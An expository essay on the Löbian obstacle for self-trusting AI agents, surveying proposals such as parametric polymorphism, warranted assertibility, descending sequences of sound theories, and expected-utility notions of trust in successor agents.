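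Choosing a weaker theory for the condition does not always help. If ψ(n) were about contradictions in PA, H₀ would prove that PA is inconsistent. But H₀ also proves that H₁, which contains PA, is consistent, so H₀ would be inconsistent.

The false belief can affect what the agents do. Suppose their goal is for one of them to press a button at some time, and each agent presses it unless it has proved that a later agent will. Agent 0 reasons that agent 1 will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. It accepts proofs in H₁, so it concludes that someone will press the button in either case, and it leaves the button alone. Agent 1 reasons about agent 2 in the same way, and so on, so nobody ever presses the button. All the agents falsely believe that the chain of trust will break at some stage, where an agent will have to press the button itself.

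### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism" avoids this false belief and uses only one theory. The name comes from programming, where it refers to code that works for any type of data. Here the proofs work for any number of steps. The theory, which we can call P, is PA with a new constant κ that stands for some unspecified natural number. For each formula φ(x), P has the axiom

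κ > 0 → ∀x (P proves φ(x) → φ⁻(x))

where φ⁻ is φ with κ−1 in place of κ. The diagonal lemma lets the axioms of P mention P.

P almost asserts its own soundness, but Löb's theorem does not apply, because P does not prove that κ is above zero. The axioms of P are true whichever number κ stands for, so P proves no false sentence of arithmetic. The proof is by induction on κ. If κ is 0, the axioms are trivially true. Suppose they are true when κ is k. Then everything P proves is also true when κ is k. So if P proves φ(x), then φ⁻(x) is true when κ is k+1, because φ⁻ with κ as k+1 is the same claim as φ with κ as k. The axioms are therefore also true when κ is k+1.

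An agent in this system takes an action only if it can prove in P that the action will cause no disaster within κ steps. Suppose it considers building a child with the same theory and the same rule.

1. The child does b only if P proves that b is safe for κ steps.
2. If κ is above zero, the axioms imply that b is safe for κ−1 steps.
3. Building the child takes one step, and the parent can check that nothing goes wrong during this step. So building the child is safe for 1 + (κ−1) steps, which is κ steps.
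4. If κ is zero, there are no steps to worry about.

In both cases, building the child is safe for κ steps, so the parent may build it. The child may build its own child for the same reason, and no generation is weaker than the one before.

From outside, we can replace κ with a thousand or a million and see that the action is safe for that long. The agent can't do this, because the axioms of P are about κ in particular. If it could infer from the child's proof that b is safe for every number of steps, it would have the unlimited trust that Löb's theorem rules out. So it acts on a guarantee for κ steps without knowing how long that is. As far as it can prove, κ might be zero, which would make the guarantee empty. It is hard to say what κ would stand for in a rational agent's beliefs, or why such an agent would care about it.

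The rule also suits some goals better than others. It works well for avoiding disasters, but if the goal is to press a button within κ steps, an agent can't approve any plan that takes time, because the plan fails if κ is zero. The agent does, however, avoid leaving the button press to its descendants.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented such constructions as evidence that the obstacle can be avoided, not as designs for real agents. They described the underlying puzzles as "only partially addressed".

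### Weaver's warranted assertibility

Both constructions change the theory but keep the rule that an agent acts on proofs of safety. Nik Weaver, who also criticised the case for Γ₀, suggested changing the rule instead. MIRI's interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* gives an example of why.

An agent wants to build a spaceship but must first prove B, the sentence "the ship will not blow up". It has an idea for a tedious proof, so it writes a program to fill in the details and proves that the program is correct. The program reports that it has found a proof. The agent now knows that a proof of B exists, but by Löb's theorem it can't in general infer B. It has to check the proof line by line, although it already knows that every line will be correct.

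We might let the agent build the ship if it can prove either B or "B is provable". This handles the first case but not a slightly more complicated one. P ≠ NP is the unproved conjecture that, for some problems, solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Suppose the agent can show that if P ≠ NP, the ship will not blow up, and that if P = NP, there is a proof that the ship will not blow up. (Weaver used the Riemann hypothesis, which was open at the time.) The agent then knows that B is either true or provable. But it can prove neither B nor "B is provable", so the rule still doesn't allow it to build the ship.

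Weaver's solution uses the philosophical notion of warranted assertibility. A statement is warranted if one can assert it with perfect rational justification. Weaver adds a predicate Box to arithmetic, so that Box(A) means that A is warranted, with axioms from which two laws follow:

- If A, then Box(A).
- If A is provable, then Box(A).

The agent may build the ship if it can prove Box(B). In the example, B is either true or provable, and Box(B) follows in both cases. The system has no law that derives A from Box(A), so it does not conflict with Löb's theorem. If A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all warranted, then "for every n, A(n)" is also warranted. Provability lacks this property, since a consistent theory can prove every instance without proving the general statement.

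In classical logic, the first law would make every statement warranted. Let λ be the sentence "λ is not warranted". If λ were true, it would be warranted by the first law, contradicting λ, so λ is false. In classical logic, it follows that λ is warranted. Since the negation of λ is also warranted, so is every statement. Weaver avoids this by not assuming that every statement is either warranted or not.

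The same idea gives chains of agents. Boxⁿ(B) means B with n boxes in front, so Box²(B) is Box(Box(B)). Each additional box makes the claim weaker and so easier to prove. An agent that needs to prove only Box⁹(B) before it builds the ship can build a successor that has to prove Box⁸(B). If the successor proves Box⁸(B), then Box⁸(B) is provable, and by the second law Box⁹(B) is true, which is enough for the parent. This chain ends after nine generations. For an infinite chain, Weaver starts with κ boxes, where κ is a nonstandard number. The next agents have κ−1 boxes, then κ−2, and the number never reaches zero. The agents all have the same strength, because replacing κ with κ+1 turns each agent into its predecessor without affecting what it can prove.

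Weaver thinks infinite chains probably can't avoid such devices, because an agent that is always allowed to delegate its goal to a copy of itself might put the task off forever, as in the button example. According to Weaver, a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong makes this precise.

Warranted assertibility removes the spaceship paradox, but it seems to me to move the question of trust to the agent's designer without answering it. Box(B) does not imply that the ship will not blow up. The designer has to decide that the agent may act on Box(B) anyway, and that decision relies on the belief that warranted statements are true. The agent can't derive that belief in its own system, any more than it could derive reflection for T. Weaver was not fully satisfied either. He preferred Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism to the other available approaches, but he felt that "something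 essential is missing" from the way people had described the problem.

### Which infinite descents are possible

Herreshoff's theories are unsound, so it is natural to look for an infinite descending sequence of sound ones. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes one found with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. With ψ(n) as before, Fₙ is PA together with the single axiom

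ψ(n) → Con(Fₙ₊₁)

Fₙ proves ψ(n), so it also proves Con(Fₙ₊₁). The proof that the Hₙ are consistent if ZFC is consistent also works for the Fₙ, with consistency in place of reflection. If every Fₙ is consistent, then the one axiom each adds to PA is true, so they are all sound.

An agent that reasons in Fₙ can trust its successor only about Π1 sentences, because consistency guarantees no more than that. The agents can therefore pursue a goal like "do not destroy the world", if a computation can check whether the world still exists at a given time. They can't use this method for goals like "press the button at some time", which are expressed by Σ1 sentences.

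The theories get weaker along the sequence, since Fₙ proves everything that Fₙ₊₁ proves and also proves that Fₙ₊₁ is consistent. But their proof-theoretic ordinals can't fall forever, so from some point on the ordinals are all the same. Fallenstein conjectured that every Fₙ has the same ordinal as PA. This is correct for the usual measure, because true arithmetical axioms do not affect it.

The logician Haim Gaifman had already asked whether a computer could generate an infinite sequence of consistent theories in which each proves the consistency of the next. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently found that it could. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) asked what happens when each theory must prove more than the consistency of the next. A theory is Πₙ-sound if every Πₙ sentence it proves is true. In the results below, every theory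 has axioms that a computer can list.

- **Consistency.** There is a computable sequence of sound extensions of PA in which each theory proves the consistency of the next. But no computer can list a sequence of consistent extensions of PA for which PA proves, in a single statement, that every theory proves the consistency of the next. (Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay)
- **Π2-soundness.** There is a computable sequence of Π2-sound extensions of EA in which each theory proves the Π2-soundness of the next. (Pakhomov and Walsh)
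- **Π3-soundness.** No computer can list a sequence of extensions of EA in which the first theory is Π3-sound and each theory proves the Π3-soundness of the next. (Pakhomov and Walsh)
- **Π¹₁-soundness.** There is no infinite sequence at all, computable or not, of Π¹₁-sound extensions of ACA₀ in which each theory proves the Π¹₁-soundness of the next. (Pakhomov and Walsh)

Łełyk and Walsh add a technical correction to the third result. Its proof uses a slightly unusual definition of provability, and with the standard definition one has to replace EA with BΣ₁, which adds an axiom schema called collection.

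The sequence for Π2-soundness again relies on a nonstandard number. Its nth theory is EA plus the axiom that some number p codes a proof of a false Σ1 sentence in a certain fragment of PA, and that p−n rounds of Π2 reflection over EA are correct. No such p exists, so the axiom is false, but it implies no false Π2 sentence. Each theory can prove that p is larger than n, and therefore that at least one round of reflection is left for the next theory.

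No device of this sort can work for Π3-soundness. Let DS be the sentence "some program lists extensions of EA such that the first is Π3-sound and each proves the Π3-soundness of the next". Assuming that DS is true leads to a contradiction by Gödel's second theorem.

1. Suppose that DS is true, and let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be a sequence of this kind.
2. Consider the claim that D₁, D₂ and all the later theories extend EA and prove the Π3-soundness of the next. This is a true Π2 sentence, because it means that for every theory on the list certain proofs exist.
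3. A Π3-sound theory is consistent with every true Π2 sentence, so D₀ is consistent with this claim.
4. D₀ also proves that D₁ is Π3-sound. Together with the claim, this means that the sequence starting with D₁ is another example of what DS describes. So D₀ is consistent with DS.
5. Since D₀ extends EA, the theory EA + DS is consistent.

EA + DS can carry out this whole argument, so it proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. Since EA is sound, DS is false.

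We can see from line 3 why the weaker notions allow infinite sequences. A theory that is only consistent, or only Π2-sound, can refute a true Π2 sentence, so it need not be consistent with the claim in line 2. In the first result, the extra condition that PA proves the claim fills this gap, because "PA proves the claim" is a Σ1 sentence and a consistent extension of PA can't refute a true Σ1 sentence.

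Uniform reflection implies Π3-soundness, so the third result also explains Herreshoff's false belief. In his sequence, every theory proves uniform reflection for the next and a computer can list the theories, so none of them can be Π3-sound, whatever sentence one uses as the condition. A sound agent can start an endless computable chain only if it requires something weaker of its successors, such as soundness for Π1 or Π2 sentences.

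If an agent's choice of successor depends on what it observes, the sequence of theories might not be computable. Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov asked whether more complicated sequences could descend forever at the level of Π₃-soundness. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how one describes the sequence. Suppose a formula gives a program for each theory's axioms, and each theory proves that the formula picks out a next theory and that any theory it picks out is Π₃-sound. Such a sequence can descend forever if the formula is Π₂, even when the theories extend BΣ₂, but not if the formula is Σ₂ and the theories extend BΣ₁. A theory in such a sequence may be unable to prove which program comes next, even though it proves that the next theory is Π₃-sound.

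For Π¹₁-soundness, even complicated sequences can't descend forever. Pakhomov and Walsh use nearly the same proof, but in ACA₀ a sequence can be any set of numbers, and the claim in line 2 becomes "there is a set that codes such a sequence". A Π¹₁-sound theory is consistent with every true sentence of this form. It follows that every Π¹₁-sound extension of ACA₀ has an ordinal rank, which is higher than the rank of any such theory it proves Π¹₁-sound. ACA₀ with α rounds of Π¹₁ reflection has rank α. So if agents require this much soundness of their successors, each generation has a lower ordinal than the last, even if nobody assigned ordinals to the agents in advance.

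Walsh notes that the theories mathematicians actually use seem to be well-ordered by consistency strength, and that every known infinite descending sequence relies on self-reference or some other logical trick. Nobody has proved that natural theories can't descend forever, because "natural" has no precise definition. But so far, an agent that wants an endless line of successors has to reason in a theory designed for that purpose.

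## How human extension of trust compares with tiling agents

Suppose that a mathematician and an artificial agent both reason in PA. The mathematician wonders whether every Goodstein sequence reaches zero. She considers PA as a whole, judges that it proves only truths, adds uniform reflection for PA, and proves that every one does. She never had a proof in PA that the larger theory is sound. If PA is consistent, no such proof exists, because it would also prove that PA is consistent.

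The agent wants to build a successor that reasons in the same larger theory. Its rule requires it to prove in PA first that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem rules this out, so the agent has to reject a successor that reasons the way the mathematician now does. It also has to reject an exact copy of itself, whereas the mathematician keeps using PA from one day to the next without asking whether she is allowed to.

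In a progression, the judgement that PA is sound appears only in the theory that comes after PA, and nothing in PA justifies adding it. A progression therefore models how someone extends her trust, whereas tiling requires the reasoner with the weaker theory to approve the extension in advance.

### The argument from human existence

People revise their methods of reasoning without a soundness proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took this as a reason for optimism. They argued that any limit Gödel's theorem places on machines applies to humans too, and that if humans have a way round it, someone could build the same method into a machine.

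The first half of the argument does not require people to be machines. In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, Schwarz considers everything that PA can deduce from a person's mathematical beliefs. If a computer could list the beliefs, and they are consistent with PA, these deductions do not include the arithmetical sentence that expresses their own consistency. Schwarz sketches a proof that the same holds for beliefs no computer could list, provided that whenever the person believes something, she also believes that she believes it. In a discussion of the post, Schwarz conceded a gap, since someone might believe in ordinary words that her beliefs are consistent without believing that particular arithmetical sentence.

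The second half is weaker than it looks. No teacher first proves that her students will reason correctly, and nobody proves that their own reasoning will be correct next week. Humans therefore show that a reasoner can manage without such proofs, but not that any reasoner can obtain them. To say what a machine would gain from the human method, we would need to know what that method is.

Human trust in PA might rest on entitlement, Horsten's idea that a person may rely on the consistency of PA without having justified it. A programmer could give an agent a similar permission by letting it act on anything that follows from PA and Con(PA). If PA is consistent, its Π1 theorems are true, so for a goal such as "no disaster ever happens" the agent could approve a child that acts only on proofs in PA. But it could not approve a child with the same permission as itself in this way, because that child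 would act on proofs in PA + Con(PA), and the agent's permission does not cover the consistency of that theory.

People might instead rely on informal proofs that use new concepts. Someone who acquires the concept of truth can prove that PA is sound, as CT(PA) does. A machine could acquire the concept too, but the proof would cover only PA, and the machine couldn't give it before acquiring the concept. An agent that still reasons in PA can't use this proof to approve a successor that reasons in CT(PA).

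Or perhaps people keep trusting what has worked until something goes wrong. This is the easiest method to program, but it gives no guarantee. When Russell found a contradiction in Frege's system, mathematicians could fix the problem, but an agent whose successor is wrong about safety may be unable to correct the mistake. The risk also accumulates. If each of 100 generations independently has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that none does is about 37 per cent.

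A machine could use any of these methods, so the second half of the argument may well be true. But none of them provides the proof that the tiling agent's rule requires.

### Programming the reflection step

An agent could be instructed to take the mathematician's step and add uniform reflection for every theory it accepts. Good made a similar suggestion in his reply to Lucas. An agent that starts from PA and follows this instruction gets stronger, and can prove Goodstein's theorem after one step, but it still can't approve a child that follows the same instruction.

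The instruction is a program, so a computer can list every sentence the agent will ever accept. These sentences form a single theory, U, which is PA with any finite number of rounds of uniform reflection. To approve the child, the parent would need reflection for U, but it has only the theorems of U, so it faces the Löbian obstacle again.

A longer instruction doesn't help. If we told the agent to combine all the finite stages and continue, or to continue along any ordering it has proved well-ordered, the instruction would still be a fixed program with a computable list of results, and the argument would apply to that list. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) likewise applies Löb's theorem to a growing series of theories, none of which can establish unrestricted reflection for itself.

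An agent that learns from teachers or experiments is not confined to one list, since what it accepts depends on what it is told. But a parent that wants a guarantee for every possible input must also cover the case where its child receives no input, and that child is still confined to one list.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that no universal certifier of improvements is possible. This result is close to Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs do. This limit seems less serious for tiling than Löb's theorem, because a parent has to certify only one child and can design that child to make the proof easy. Löb's theorem blocks the proof even for such a child.

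### Alexander on theories that vouch for one another

A theory might include the information that everything another theory proves is true, and might also specify which program lists that theory's theorems. In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander (2020) studied how much of this information the theories in a family can have about themselves and one another. Alexander adds a new symbol for each theory i to the language of arithmetic, which allows sentences such as "theory i proves φ". A family is true if all its axioms hold when the numbers are the ordinary ones and each symbol has its intended meaning.

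Under mild assumptions, a true theory can't contain both a specification of its own program and the local reflection principle that whatever it proves is true. Without the specification, "I prove φ" contains a new symbol, and the diagonal lemma does not apply to it. Adding the specification makes the sentence equivalent to an ordinary arithmetical statement about the program, and Halbach's five-line argument against local reflection then produces a contradiction.

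Alexander shows that a theory can state its own truth or identify its own program, provided it does not do both. The result concerns families of true theories arranged in a computably listable order with no infinite descent. In one such family, each theory identifies the program of every theory, including its own, but states the truth only of the theories below it. In another, each theory states its own truth and that of the theories below it, but identifies only the programs of those below it. It can also state that every theory in the family has some program.

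A tiling agent that copies its own code resembles a member of the family that knows all the programs, while a person may be more like a member of the other family. Carlson had already proved Reinhardt's conjecture that someone can consistently trust herself and believe that she is some machine, as long as she doesn't know which. If that is how people manage, it is a problem for the argument from human existence. One could keep a machine equally ignorant, but it would lose the benefit as soon as it read its own source code, which it would need to do to design a copy.

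Alexander proves that some orders with infinite descent still admit true families of both types, because otherwise one could define the well-founded orders using only arithmetic and a truth predicate for arithmetic, which is known to be impossible. Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem on Π3-soundness seems to imply that no computer could list an endless descent in one of these families, at least if the theories contain PA. If the theories also have a predicate for ordinal notations and a few basic axioms about it, no true family of either type can descend forever.

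*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander 2019) presents a short proof of the ordinal version in terms of reasoners whose knowledge a computer can list. It uses a simpler rule for ordinal notations than Kleene's. A program is a notation if everything it outputs is a notation, and it then names the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal its outputs name. A program that outputs nothing names 0. Alexander defines a reasoner's intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which the reasoner knows a notation.

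Reasoner A "totally endorses" reasoner B if A knows that B is truthful and, for each formula φ(x), knows a program that lists exactly the numbers n for which B knows φ(n). If A also knows the rule for notations, A must be more intelligent than B in this sense.

1. A knows a program n that lists exactly the numbers B knows to be notations.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that every number on the list is a notation.
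3. By the rule, n is itself a notation, and A knows this too.
4. The ordinal that n names is above every ordinal for which B knows a notation.

Ordinals can't decrease forever, so there is no infinite chain of reasoners in which each totally endorses the next. In particular, no reasoner totally endorses itself. This holds whether or not the ordinal measures intelligence.

Alexander uses the result to question the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. A designer presumably knows its creation's code and wants it to believe only mathematical truths. A designer that knows it has succeeded totally endorses its creation, which must then be less intelligent than the designer. Alexander allows one exception, in which two designers each write part of the code and keep it secret from the other, so that neither knows the whole program.

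The theorem restricts only designers that insist on knowing in advance that their creation is truthful. A simpler exception is therefore a designer that knows its creation's code without knowing that the creation is truthful. A mathematician who adds reflection to PA becomes a reasoner with more ordinals than before, even though PA does not prove the reflection principle she adds. A designer willing to take a similar step can build something more intelligent than itself, in Alexander's sense.

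### Dropping the demand for a soundness proof

In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a LessWrong post, Rogers proposes to drop that requirement. Rogers interprets Yudkowsky and Herreshoff as using "trust" to mean a formal proof that another agent's conclusions will be true. But no agent can justify its reasoning from first principles, and people reason anyway. Rogers concludes that every agent must hold beliefs about the soundness of its logic that are not theorems of that logic. Rogers thinks such a belief should cover proofs in the same logic from any source, including a subordinate.

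This is a fair description of the mathematician, but it is not yet a design for an agent. Suppose an agent reasons in a logic L and also acts on its belief that L is sound. A commenter objected that the agent then effectively reasons in a larger system, L′, which consists of L and that belief. The agent can trust a subordinate that acts only on proofs in L, but not one that also acts on the belief, so it can't trust a copy of itself.

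Rogers replied that the subordinate's further beliefs don't matter as long as it supplies valid proofs in L, and that making sure it acts as promised is a separate problem. That works for a subordinate that only proves theorems. But if the subordinate must decide whether to delegate, it needs those beliefs, and the parent has to judge decisions based on L′. The commenter's objection seems right to me because Rogers has explained why a reasoner may trust L, which is not enough for a chain of agents that all reason in the same way.

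In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) changes the logic instead. Standard logics of knowledge include a truth axiom (whatever an agent knows is true) and imply positive introspection (if an agent knows something, she knows that she knows it). They also include necessitation, by which the agent knows everything the logic proves. If the logic can express self-referential sentences, Löb's argument shows that she knows every sentence, including false ones. The standard logic of belief, which requires beliefs to be consistent rather than true, fails in a similar way.

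Ahrenbach's two logics drop positive introspection for both knowledge and belief. One logic instead requires that a person who believes something does not believe that she doesn't know it. The other requires only that she does not *know* that she doesn't know it. Ahrenbach finds this more realistic for people, who are often unsure whether their beliefs amount to knowledge.

The truth axiom and necessitation lead to a contradiction even without positive introspection. Halbach's five-line argument needs only these two principles, so it still works if we replace "S proves" with "she knows". Schwarz discusses a version of this argument, called the Knower paradox, and concludes that our concept of mathematical knowledge may be subtly inconsistent. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like agents must express self-referential sentences, so neither logic is safe for knowledge. The argument doesn't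 apply to belief, which has no truth axiom. But without that axiom, a parent can't infer that an action is safe from the fact that its child believes so.

### Expected utility instead of proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This suggests replacing the demand for proof with a comparison of expected results. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes this approach and defines an agent as trusting its later self if, given the chance to modify that later self in certain ways, it would not prefer to do so.

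Their agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. Suppose that a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that reconsiders after seeing heads would keep its $10, so before the toss it has a reason to modify itself so that it will pay. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no such reason.

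In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. Demski and his co-authors assume that a policy's expected utility depends only on outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equivalent that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because it violates the Vingean principle. The agent settles every decision at the start, so it has no later reasoning to trust.

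Another version chooses each action separately, when the agent needs it, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent presses a button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. An agent that foresaw this would want to modify itself, so a tiling theorem has to exclude such cases. Demski and colleagues prove that this version never strictly prefers a self-modifying action under five assumptions:

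- Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and does not force further modifications.
- Forcing a later action by self-modification has the same expected utility as only appearing to modify oneself, given that one would take the later action anyway.
- When the agent considers a later choice only as "whichever action is best in combination", it expects at least as much utility as the best actual combination would give.
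- The agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own is also best in combination with its other choice.
- The agent knows its own decision procedure, though not which actions the procedure will select.

This theorem fits the Vingean principle better, since the agent reasons about its later choices without knowing what they are. But the third assumption is very strong. Demski and his co-authors compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they admit it almost violates the principle again. The assumption has much the same role as the reflection axiom the proof-based agent needed, because it makes the agent's confidence in its later choices a premise.

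The agent also needs to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. A framework by Christiano and others handles these without contradiction but is not computationally feasible. Demski and his co-authors conjecture that logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, could be adapted to do this. They have not yet proved a tiling theorem for such an agent.

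Even a complete theorem of this kind would guarantee less than the proof-based agent wanted. Apart from the limit on self-modifications, the assumptions concern only what the agent expects or believes. An agent whose expectations are badly wrong could satisfy them, in which case it would not want to change itself and would remain wrong.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited horizon. People often trust each other on similar terms, but they can usually check the results and withdraw their trust before much depends on it.
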